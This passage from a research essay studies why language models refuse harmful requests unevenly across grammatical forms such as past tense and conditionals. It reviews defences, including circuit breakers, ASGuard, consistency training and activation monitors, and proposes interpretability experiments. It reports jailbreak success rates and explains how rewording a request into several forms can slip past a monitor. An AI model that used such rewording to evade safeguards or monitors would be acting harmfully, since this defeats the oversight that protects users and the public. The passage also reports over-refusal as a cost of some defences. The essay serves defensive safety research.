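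In Llama-3.1, circuit breakers stopped every past-tense request, but the model lost most of its ability to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. It refused 84.8 per cent of the harmless prompts and 85.1 per cent of a separate set of toxic ones, compared with 28.9 and 88.5 per cent before circuit-breaker training. A defence that blocks nearly everything will also block past-tense requests, so this success is not evidence that circuit breakers act on a representation of harm common to all tenses.

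The training probably barely changed Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2. The attack success rate fell by only 4 points in Qwen2.5 and 2 in Gemma-2, and refusals of harmless prompts changed by less than 1 point. These small effects probably don't show that past-tense requests take a route the defence doesn't cover, because the rerouting loss penalised unchanged activations on requests of exactly this kind. Park and colleagues used different layers and training settings for each model, and other choices might have worked better.

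Representation bending achieved the best trade-off in the table on Qwen2.5, where it cut attack success by 21 points without increasing refusals of harmless prompts, although refusals of toxic prompts fell from 79.5 to 75.4 per cent. On Llama-3.1, the same method more than doubled refusals of harmless prompts. Since the grammatical change was the same throughout, the model and the training settings must matter a great deal.

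### Rescaling the heads linked to the past tense

ASGuard targets the attention heads that Park and colleagues had found only in the circuits of successful past-tense requests. It has three stages:

1. Multiply each chosen head's output H by a vector s, entry by entry, and train only the vectors until the model refuses harmful past-tense requests.
2. Hold the vectors fixed and fine-tune the rest of the model on refusals.
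3. Remove the vectors.

The chosen heads are already suppressed during the second stage, so the rest of the model has to learn to refuse without their usual contribution. Park and colleagues compare this to an earlier method in which steering a model towards an undesirable trait during training can make it more resistant to that trait.

Rescaling alone cut the success rate of past-tense attacks on Llama-3.1 from 42 to 13 per cent, but it also lowered the model's score on the MMLU knowledge test from 68.2 to 64.3. In Gemma-2, it lowered the MMLU score from 72.2 to 50.3. The full procedure left MMLU scores almost unchanged in all four models. Its main drawback is over-refusal, which increased in all four models and rose from 12.9 to 70.5 per cent in Qwen2.5.

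Park and colleagues nevertheless report the best overall balance for ASGuard on three of the four models. Their index of overall balance gives the rise in refusals of harmless prompts only a sixth of the weight. On Qwen2.5, ASGuard scores 58.8 and fine-tuning with a large share of past-tense refusals scores 58.7, although the fine-tuned model refuses 98.5 per cent of the harmless prompts and would be close to useless.

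If ASGuard worked by repairing a pathway specific to the past tense, its effect should depend on which heads it rescales. Park and colleagues tested this in Llama-3.1 by applying the full procedure to ten random heads outside their tense circuits.

| Heads rescaled | Past-tense requests answered | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| None (no defence) | 42% | 28.9% |
| Heads linked to the past tense | 8% | 66.8% |
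| Random heads | 5% | 89.0% |

Using random heads lowered the attack success rate even further, so stopping past-tense requests does not depend on choosing the right heads. Choosing them does seem to make the defence more selective, which is some evidence that the chosen heads are relevant, but the comparison used only one random set in one model.

The defended Llama-3.1 also became more resistant to attacks unrelated to tense. The success rate fell from 15 to 1 per cent for adversarial suffixes and from 30 to 15 per cent for requests translated into formal logic. Park and colleagues count this as robust generalisation, but we would also expect it from a model that had become more inclined to refuse in general. The method had also found almost entirely different heads for those attacks. The results are therefore better evidence of the strength of refusal training than of a past-tense pathway.

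### Refusing later in the reply

Another possibility is that grammar affects only the first few tokens of the reply, which normally determine whether a model refuses or answers. Deep alignment addresses this weakness by training the model on examples in which a harmful request is followed by the start of a harmful answer and then a refusal. The model learns to refuse even after it has begun to comply. This method uses example text and does not act on activations directly.

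Klerings and colleagues tested a version of Gemma-2 9B trained this way. The difference in attack success between commands and the worst form fell only from 25 to 19 points. If grammar mattered only at the start of the reply, a model that had learned to stop later in the reply should have closed more of the gap. With 100 requests, the 6-point drop could also be partly chance. The gap does not measure how often the model answered each form, so it could even shrink because attacks phrased as commands succeeded more often.

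### What a defence needs in each case

The four meanings of "different internal pathways" call for different defences.

| How the forms differ | What the defence needs |
|---|---|
| Only in their activations | Training examples in varied forms |
| In the strength of the signal to one mechanism | A lower threshold, or a correction for grammatical form |
| In early components that feed a shared stage | Action after the routes join |
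| In largely distinct components | Coverage of each route |

A lower threshold is the simplest change but has a built-in cost. In the invented one-detector model, the score is harm + 0.6 × imperative signal, and the signal is 1 for a command and 0.2 for a conditional. With a threshold of θ, the defence acts on requests whose harm reaches these levels:

commands: θ − 0.6

conditionals: θ − 0.12

At the original scrambling threshold of 1.5, the defence acts on commands with a harm value above 0.90 and on conditionals above 1.38. To catch conditionals with a harm value of 0.90, the defence needs a threshold of 1.02. It then also acts on every command above 0.42, including the harmless but alarming ones at 0.50. Lowering the threshold therefore catches more conditionals but blocks more harmless commands, because the two levels differ by 0.48 at any threshold. The difference disappears only if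 the defence subtracts the imperative part of the score or uses a separate threshold for each form.

If different early components feed a shared stage, a defence has to act after the routes have joined, where the grammatical forms share a representation of harm, but before that representation is combined with the decision to refuse. At the last token of the prompt, the refusal signal already combines harm with other factors. It is presumably low for a harmful request phrased as a conditional that the model is about to answer, so a defence that reads only this signal would also miss the request. The right stage may not be near the end of the model. In the study of Sarvam-30B, languages shared a harm direction in the middle layers, while the experts most associated with harm differed in the last layer.

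Defences would require the most work if the model processed the grammatical forms through largely distinct components. Protecting the components that handle commands would do little for conditionals, and a form missing from the training set might have components of its own. Training examples in all eight forms would cover the known pathways but could miss others, such as one for requests inside an embedded clause.

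A defence can avoid part of this difficulty by acting on the answer. As a reply grows, each new token depends more on what the model has already written, so the internal state that produces the tenth line of a harmful answer probably depends less on the grammar of the request. The assumption behind circuit breakers is most plausible at this stage. In Llama-3, circuit breakers cut the success rate of attacks that supply the opening of a harmful answer from 84.9 to 3.3 per cent, so they can evidently act after such an answer has begun. The grammar of the request may still have some effect, because a question about the past often draws an answer in the past tense.

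Training examples in varied forms would help in all four cases, so a developer can use them without first determining how the model processes each form. But past-tense circuit breakers had weak results on Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2, so including a form in the training set does not guarantee protection.

### Training a model to have the same activations

Consistency training addresses the difference between forms directly. A developer takes two versions of a prompt that should get the same treatment and trains the model to process them alike. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, write the general loss as an average over prompts x and pairs of variations τ₁ and τ₂:

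loss = average of d(f(x, τ₁), f(x, τ₂))

Here f is whatever should stay the same, and d measures how much it differs. f can be the output text, the residual stream, the activations inside the MLP blocks or the attention pattern, and this choice determines where in the model the method acts.

Activation consistency training uses the residual stream. Alex Irpan and co-authors introduced it in 2025 and reported that consistency training helps against jailbreaks and sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user. The loss is the mean squared difference over all layers l and all tokens t that the two prompts share:

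loss = mean over l and t of ‖h̃(l, t) − h(l, t)‖²

The activation h comes from a clean prompt, and h̃ comes from the same prompt with misleading text around it, such as a role for the model to play or a hint that the user prefers a wrong answer.

Gautam and colleagues compared this method, which matches the residual stream, with versions that match MLP activations or attention patterns. On a sycophancy test where an untrained model scores 1 and lower is better, matching attention scored 0.019 and matching MLP activations scored 0.19, averaged over five models. Matching the residual stream was best on a second sycophancy test. On jailbreaks, matching attention produced the largest improvement, but the difference from matching the residual stream was within the margin of error.

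The same methods failed on other problems. All three versions that match internal states made Gemma-3 27B show more signs of distress after a user repeatedly rejected its answers. They also gave the model almost nothing to learn from when an attacker supplied the opening of the reply. This is probably because the two prompts are identical up to that opening, and later tokens don't affect the activations of earlier ones, so the activations for the shared tokens already match.

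Training a model to behave better in one setting can also make it behave worse in another. When the researchers trained Gemma-3 27B to produce the same calm output despite repeated rejection, its attack success rate on harmful requests rose from 49 to 87 per cent. They suggest it had learned to keep engaging under pressure, which is the wrong response to a harmful request.

Gautam and colleagues did not test grammatical variants, and their method would need some adaptation to test them. Their prompts add text around an unchanged request, which makes it easy to match tokens, whereas a change of grammar alters the request itself. The command and the present-tense question about roses share the words "prune a rose bush", but "rose-bush pruning" reorders the words and changes "prune" to "pruning". It would be better to compare the post-instruction tokens, which are the same for every form and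 come after the whole request.

Training a model to treat all forms alike also requires choosing which form the others should match, because consistency can spread bad behaviour as well as good. In Gemma-2 2B, commands are the safest choice. If training made the model treat every conditional like its command, harmful answers to conditionals would fall from 24 to 0 per 100 requests, but refusals of harmless look-alikes would rise from 8 to 25. Matching commands to conditionals would have the opposite effect. Matching activations at every layer could also erase differences that the model needs, such as the one between a question about history and a request for instructions.

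One result gives some hope that training on a few grammatical forms would carry over to the rest. In Gemma-3 4B, the three methods that match internal states changed the residual stream in similar directions. Copying a single middle-layer activation from a trained model into the original recovered 78 per cent of the accuracy gain on questions where training had corrected a sycophantic answer. If consistency training on grammar also worked through one concentrated change, that change might apply to forms outside the training set. However, the experiment covered only sycophancy, and it showed where the correction acts, which may not be where the original difference arises.

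### What a monitor needs

A monitor reads activations without changing them and stops the model when it detects harm. Zou and colleagues trained two monitors, a linear classifier and a small neural network, on the same examples as the circuit breakers. The monitors checked every token of the reply and replaced it all with a refusal if any token scored as harmful. The researchers set the threshold so that false alarms on everyday conversations were about as common as with circuit breakers. The table gives the average attack success rate over plain requests and four kinds of attack.

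| Model | No defence | Linear monitor | Small-network monitor | Circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 80.6% | 19.0% | 14.3% | 11.2% |
| Llama-3 8B | 32.6% | 9.0% | 6.8% | 3.1% |

The monitors come fairly close to circuit breakers in robustness, but none of the attackers knew about the monitors or tried to evade them. Zou and colleagues attribute the monitors' robustness to checking the entire reply. This should also help against grammatical variants of a request, for the same reason that any defence acting on the answer should.

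Harm and grammatical form must be unrelated in a monitor's training data, so every form should appear among both the harmful and the harmless examples. If most harmful examples were commands and most harmless ones were questions, the monitor could learn to detect grammatical mood rather than harm, as probes for harm may already have done. If the monitor reads replies, its examples should include replies to every form of request, since a past-tense question and a command can produce differently worded replies.

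Developers need to check the threshold on each grammatical form separately, counting missed harmful answers and false alarms as separate errors. They also need to set it using whole replies. If each token had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a false alarm and the errors were independent, the monitor would wrongly flag about 3 per cent of harmless 300-token replies and about 10 per cent of harmless 1,000-token replies. The real figures would be lower because errors on neighbouring tokens are not independent, but a form that leads to longer replies could still cause more false alarms.

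A user may be able to get past a monitor by rephrasing a request, even if the monitor has the same error rate on every grammatical form. Suppose it misses 5 per cent of harmful answers in each of the eight forms. If it misses the same requests in every form, trying all eight doesn't help the user. If the misses are independent, at least one form gets through for 34 per cent of requests (1 − 0.95⁸). Safety across grammatical forms therefore depends on how often the monitor catches every variant of a request, which the error rates for individual forms don't show.

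## How the claim could be tested

Nobody has yet traced how a model refuses the same request in different grammatical forms. The experiment proposed below would do this, and aims to separate four possible meanings of "different internal pathways". Researchers have already used most of its methods on other material. They have compared circuits across wordings of simple tasks, moved single pieces of information between prompts, and traced individual refusals. The new parts are applying these methods to matched harmful requests in several grammatical forms, having people check that the forms mean the same thing, and separating refused prompts from answered ones.

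### Crossing form with harm

Every request needs a harmful and a harmless version, each written in every grammatical form. With two forms, that makes four kinds of prompt. In the invented one-detector model, the refusal score is harm + 0.6 × imperative signal. If harm is 0.8 in the harmful version and 0 in the harmless one, the model would score the four prompts as follows.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Effect of harm |
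|---|---|---|---|
| Command | 1.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Conditional | 0.92 | 0.12 | 0.80 |
| Effect of form | 0.48 | 0.48 | |

Here the form changes the score by 0.48 whether or not the request is harmful. If the model multiplied the two signals, the form would make no difference to harmless requests. The four prompts could therefore show whether a real model adds or multiplies the two signals, as long as the measure of refusal has not levelled off for any of them. They cannot show how many pathways there are, because the two-detector model gives the same four scores. They are mainly useful for patching, where the harmless version in the same form serves as the corrupted prompt.

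The prompts of Klerings and colleagues already include harmful and harmless requests in each of eight forms, but their 100 harmful requests are far fewer than the 800 prompts that Rai and colleagues used for each variant. The harmless versions should also have the same number of tokens as the harmful ones, much like the cleaned requests of Wang and colleagues.

Human raters then need to check that the two forms in each pair mean the same thing, for example by judging whether a good answer to one would fully satisfy someone who had asked the other. They should judge both directions, because a finished poem might satisfy someone who asked how people praise roses, but a description of such poems would not satisfy someone who asked for a poem. The raters should not know which forms models tend to refuse. Only pairs that pass in both directions should enter the main analysis.

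How the existing variants were produced is another reason to check them. The model that reworded the requests sometimes refused, and after five failed attempts the researchers reworded the test request by hand. The most alarming requests may therefore differ slightly in style from the rest.

Comparing all eight forms would mean testing 28 pairs, so it would be sensible to start with the command, the present-tense question and the conditional. The first two are closest in meaning, and the conditional has the largest gap in refusal.

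### Keeping the reply separate from the wording

If a researcher finds one circuit using commands the model refused and another using conditionals it answered, any difference between the circuits could come from whether the model refused or answered, instead of from the grammar. The tense circuits of Park and colleagues have the same problem. Researchers can avoid it by comparing grammatical forms only among prompts that the model refuses, and separately among prompts that it answers.

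Gemma-2 2B could be used for this comparison only among refused prompts, because it refused 76 of the requests in both forms and 24 only as commands, but answered none in both. Comparing answered prompts would require a model that sometimes answers commands. Gemma-2 9B is a candidate, since it refused harmful commands in only 90 per cent of attempts.

Selecting prompts by their outcome also selects for harm. The one-detector model refuses commands with a harm value of at least 0.60 and conditionals with a harm value of at least 1.08, so the requests it refuses in both forms are the most blatantly harmful. A real model might handle both forms of those requests alike and still treat the two forms of a borderline request differently. Requests that the model refuses as commands but answers as conditionals therefore need a separate analysis, using a graded measure such as the log-odds of a refusal.

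### Patching at the tokens that every form shares

Activation patching needs matching token positions, but two forms of a request differ in length and word order, so their positions do not match. The seventh token might be a verb in the command and a pronoun in the conditional. EAP-IG has the same problem because it subtracts activations position by position.

Every grammatical form of a request is followed by the same post-instruction tokens from the chat template, so activations can be patched between forms at those positions. Cheng and colleagues searched these tokens for the most effective refusal direction and found it at the last token in Gemma-2 2B, the fourth from last in Llama-3.2 3B and the eighth from last in Qwen3 8B. Because the best position varies by model, patching all these tokens would be safest.

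Patching the template tokens shows what information reaches them, but not how the model computed it from the request. To trace that computation, researchers would also have to patch the request's tokens. They could do this within one grammatical form, where the harmful and harmless versions have equal length, but not between forms, where the lengths differ.

### Circuits, ceilings and transfer

The next step is to find a circuit for each form and compare the overlap between forms with the split-half ceiling, which is the overlap between circuits found from two halves of the same form's prompts. Wu and colleagues measured a similar ceiling for simple tasks. They drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000 and compared all six pairs of circuits, which gives an average overlap and a spread.

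Suppose the ceiling is 0.70 and the floor, the overlap between circuits for unrelated tasks, is 0.10. An overlap of 0.66 between commands and conditionals would then be 93 per cent of the way from the floor to the ceiling, and an overlap of 0.35 would be 42 per cent. Suppose also that each form's own circuit has a faithfulness of 0.90 and that sampling noise accounts for differences of up to 0.06. The table gives five possible results.

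| Overlap between forms | Command circuit, tested on conditionals | Conditional circuit, tested on commands | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.66 | 0.88 | 0.87 | No sign of separate pathways |
| 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.50 | A few connections specific to each form do essential work |
| 0.35 | 0.87 | 0.86 | The circuits differ, but either can serve both forms |
| 0.35 | 0.87 | 0.45 | The command circuit includes most of what conditionals need |
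| 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.15 | The forms depend on different components |

An overlap of 0.35 appears in three rows with three different interpretations, so the transfer scores are needed to tell them apart. Both circuits must also have the same number of edges, or a one-way transfer might only reflect their difference in size.

The last row does not show whether the forms share a final stage. A hybrid circuit could test this by combining the conditional circuit's connections up to some layer with the command circuit's connections after it. If the hybrid scored 0.85 on conditionals, where the full command circuit scored only 0.20, the later part of the command circuit would work for both forms. Moving the dividing layer earlier until the hybrid fails would locate the point where the pathways join. A join in the last few layers would be little evidence of a shared stage, because a hybrid divided there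 is almost entirely the conditional circuit.

### Grouping prompts without naming their form

Finding one circuit per form assumes that form is what matters. A model might instead process requests about fraud differently from requests about harassment, whatever their grammar. A method from Rai and colleagues can look for groups of prompts without being told what distinguishes them. It works as follows:

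1. Score every connection for each prompt separately.
2. For each prompt, keep the smallest set of connections that accounts for 99 per cent of the total score.
3. Compress these very long lists into 20 numbers per prompt, and sort the prompts into clusters with similar numbers.
4. Find a circuit for each cluster and test it on all the prompts.

In GPT-2 small, the method sorted prompts about givers and recipients and prompts with repeated sequences into seven clusters, none of which mixed the two tasks. Within a task, Rai and colleagues tested it on the seven pairs of variants whose circuits failed to transfer in either direction. At least 87 per cent of the prompts landed in a cluster dominated by one variant, compared with 50 per cent for random groups. The clusters' circuits divided cleanly, each working on a different variant, in only four of the seven pairs. For variants whose circuits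 transferred in one or both directions, the clusters were not consistently better than random groups.

To test refusal, researchers should use the method to cluster refused harmful prompts written in all the chosen forms. If the prompts cluster by grammatical form, that would support separate pathways. Clustering by topic would suggest that the pathways differ for another reason. If the clusters follow neither, that would be only weak evidence of a shared pathway, because the method often misses subtle differences. Researchers should also check whether the clusters reflect prompt length, which varies with form.

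The grouping also guards against merging two mechanisms into one faithful circuit, as happened when Rai and colleagues mixed sums with questions about boxes. Only 28 per cent of the merged circuit's connections appeared in both tasks' separate circuits.

### Swapping one piece of information at a time

Transfer tests compare whole circuits. To learn which information differs between grammatical forms, researchers would have to replace only the information about harm in an activation, or only the information about grammar. This is difficult because a model rarely stores one kind of information in a single neuron.

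Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate the problem with a tiny network. It should output "true" only when both of its inputs, p and q, are 1. It has two neurons and outputs "true" when their sum exceeds 1.8:

neuron 1 = 0.94p − 0.34q

neuron 2 = 0.34p + 0.94q

With p = 0 and q = 1, the sum is 0.60, so the output is "false". Suppose a researcher, believing that neuron 1 stores p, replaces its value with the one from a run where both inputs are 1. The sum rises to only 1.54 and the output stays "false", although changing p to 1 should have made it "true". The swap fails because each neuron holds a mixture of p and q. Rotating the pair of values by 20 degrees puts p and q in separate coordinates. If the researcher swaps only the p coordinate and rotates back, the sum is 1.88 and the output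 is "true".

Distributed alignment search finds such a rotation automatically. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes it as a form of activation patching in a transformed basis. If h is the activation in the prompt being changed and s is the activation in the source prompt, the method computes:

new h = Q⁻¹[(1 − m) ⊙ Qh + m ⊙ Qs]

Q is the rotation, m is a list of ones and zeros that marks which rotated coordinates to take from the source, and ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The researcher first states an algorithm that the model might follow, such as "refuse if harm plus the imperative signal is high enough". Training then adjusts Q, with the model's weights fixed, until the swaps change the output as the algorithm predicts. The score, called interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of new swaps that produce the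 predicted result. Méloux and colleagues explain that a perfect score means every swap has the same effect in the network as in the algorithm.

The original method needs a manual search for the number of coordinates to swap. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) removes that search by learning the mask m as well, and applies the method to Alpaca, an early instruction-following language model.

For refusal, researchers could learn a harm subspace from commands alone, by swapping activations between harmful and harmless commands at the template tokens, and then apply it unchanged to conditionals. To find the grammatical subspace, they could add to each everyday request a question about whether it was a command or a hypothetical, and find the coordinates that change the model's answer. Because everyday requests contain no harm, this subspace could not pick up information about harm.

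Three swaps on a harmful conditional would distinguish the main possibilities. The table compares the two invented models from earlier with a variant of the one-detector model. The variant has no imperative signal, but it scores the same harm as 1.40 in a command and only 0.92 in a conditional. All three models refuse when the score reaches 1.2.

| Invented model | No swap | Harm taken from a harmless conditional | Harm taken from the matching command | Grammar taken from the matching command |
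|---|---|---|---|---|
| One detector, weaker imperative signal | 0.92 | 0.12 | 0.92 | 1.40 |
| One detector, harm registers more weakly | 0.92 | 0 | 1.40 | 0.92 |
| Two detectors | 0.92 | 0.92 | 2.32 | 1.40 |

Only the swap with a harmless conditional can distinguish one pathway from two. In the two-detector model, the harm subspace for commands belongs to a detector that is inactive on conditionals, so replacing its value with one from another conditional changes nothing. The swaps with the matching command can produce a refusal under any of the models, but researchers can use them together to tell whether a single pathway receives a weaker harm signal or a weaker imperative signal. The grammatical swap works only if researchers intervene before the point where the detectors use the grammatical form.

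Reblitz-Richardson's swaps between morally opposed requests are the nearest precedent in work on refusal, but they did not compare different forms of the request. The closest precedent for changes of wording is *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, in which Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They could separately change the operation (from opposites to synonyms), the word (from "small" to "hot") and the language of the answer. Features found with an English prompt also worked in the French and Chinese ones. The change from opposites to synonyms needed unnaturally strong activations, but it took effect at about the same strength in all three languages. The same measurement would be useful for grammar. If conditionals needed much stronger activations than commands before the model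 refused, that would be consistent with a weaker signal in a shared mechanism.

### What could go wrong with a learned subspace

Distributed alignment search needs a lot of data. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025), which applies it to networks that handle numbers, uses 10,000 swaps for training and 1,000 for validation and testing. Pairing each of 100 harmful commands with each of 100 harmless ones would also give 10,000 swaps, but from only 200 different texts, so the rotation could fit the words in those texts instead of harm. Researchers should therefore hold out whole requests, and preferably whole topics, from training.

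Even a perfect score can be misleading about what a subspace represents. Geiger and colleagues trained a language model to judge whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ in a single word, such as "dog" and "mammal". They found a subspace that behaved exactly as if it recorded whether one word implies the other, but it actually contained separate representations of the two words. A "harm" subspace might likewise contain representations of the request's verb and noun. A useful control would be to swap the subspace's contents between two equally harmful requests on different topics. If the subspace represents only harm, the swap should not change whether the model refuses.

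A swap also combines parts of two activations into one that the model might never produce by itself. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* examines such activations. Researchers could compare swapped activations with natural ones and discard any that fall far outside the normal range.

### Comparing attribution graphs

The tests so far can locate a difference between forms but don't explain what the components represent. An attribution graph helps by tracing a single output back through interpretable features. Lindsey and colleagues build one by replacing the model's MLP blocks with a second network, which has 30 million features across all layers. This replacement does not reproduce the model exactly, so they add error nodes for whatever is missing. They keep the attention patterns fixed to those of the original model. They then calculate how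 much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output, remove the unimportant features and group the rest by meaning. Because the graph describes the replacement, researchers need to test its explanations by suppressing features in the original model.

The method has worked on refusals. Claude 3.5 Haiku usually starts a refusal with "I", so Lindsey and colleagues worked backwards from that token. They found that features for particular dangers feed into general features for harmful requests, which then promote a refusal. Their evidence suggests that the model learns about particular dangers during pretraining and that fine-tuning connects the features for those dangers to the general ones.

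Researchers would make graphs for the command and the conditional and check which features appear in both. They should count active features separately from features that matter for the output. In the experiment on opposites, 20 of the 27 features in the language-independent groups were active in all three languages, but only 10 appeared in all three simplified graphs. So a low count of shared features in the simplified graphs would not establish separate pathways. Graphs for two different harmful commands would provide a baseline for the overlap.

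The graphs could also help researchers choose which grammatical features to swap. The imperative latent came from a search that relied partly on automatic labels. *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior* (Goel, Kauvar and Turner) argues for choosing features by their connections to later parts of the model instead. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) presents a library for finding, displaying and verifying such feature circuits.

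Attribution graphs do not explain why a feature stayed inactive, so they work better for conditionals that the model refuses than for those it answers. They also take attention patterns as given, without explaining why the heads attend where they do. In the experiment on opposites, the graph did not show a crucial step that worked by changing what the attention heads attended to. A change of grammar might well act the same way, so researchers would also have to measure attention from the template tokens to the request.

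### What each meaning predicts

| What differs between the forms | Circuit transfer | Removing harm from conditionals, using the subspace learned on commands | Giving conditionals the command's grammatical signal | Attribution graphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the activations | Works both ways | Lowers the refusal score as much as in commands | Changes little | Differ mainly in early features for wording |
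| The strength of a signal to one mechanism | Works both ways | Lowers the refusal score | Restores refusal, unless harm itself registers more weakly | Contain the same features, some of them less active |
| Early components that feed a shared final stage | Fails, but a hybrid with the command's later connections works | Has little effect before the routes join, but works afterwards | May restore refusal | Lead from different early features to the same later ones |
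| Most components | Fails both ways, and so does the hybrid until near the end | Has little effect until near the end | May restore refusal | Share few features between the request and the reply |

If only the activations differed, there would also be no gap in refusal between requests that people judge to mean the same. Where a gap remains, transfer and the removal of harm are the most informative tests. Restoring refusal with a grammatical signal would be the most striking result, but it would be consistent with three of the four rows.

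These tests are easiest when the model's decision is expressed in one token, but a refusal can begin in many ways or come late in the reply. To address this, Cheng and colleagues supply a finished reply, treat every position in it as a separate patching test and average the results. They run the test in both directions, once with the steered reply and once with the unsteered one. Researchers could adapt this method to grammatical variants by supplying the same refusal, and then the same answer, after every form.

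Multiple-choice questions offer a simpler measure. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 questions with two possible answers. It answered all of them correctly, but only 48.1 per cent after a statement that the user meant to do harm with the answer. Suppressing one refusal feature brought accuracy back to 93 per cent. Researchers could ask for the same letter with a question or a command and still measure a single token. The results are preliminary, and choosing a wrong answer is not the same as refusing.

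Incomplete feature dictionaries are another limitation. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from their graphs for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. If the method failed more often on conditionals, the successful graphs would give a biased comparison. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues also found that the refusal feature interacted with parts of the activations that their features did not capture. Transfer tests and learned subspaces avoid this problem because they use the model's own activations.

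Backup components can take over when a single component is disabled and hide its role, so researchers should disable components in groups. For example, when Goel, Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the harm feature on the correct answer, accuracy did not reliably recover. They think this may be because the model assesses harm in many layers at once.

Scoring every connection in Llama-3.1 8B produces about a million values per prompt, so a practical first study would use two or three open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, including at least one that sometimes answers harmful commands. The size of these models would limit how far the results generalise. Outside researchers could not repeat the study on a closed model, because every step after collecting the replies requires access to the activations.
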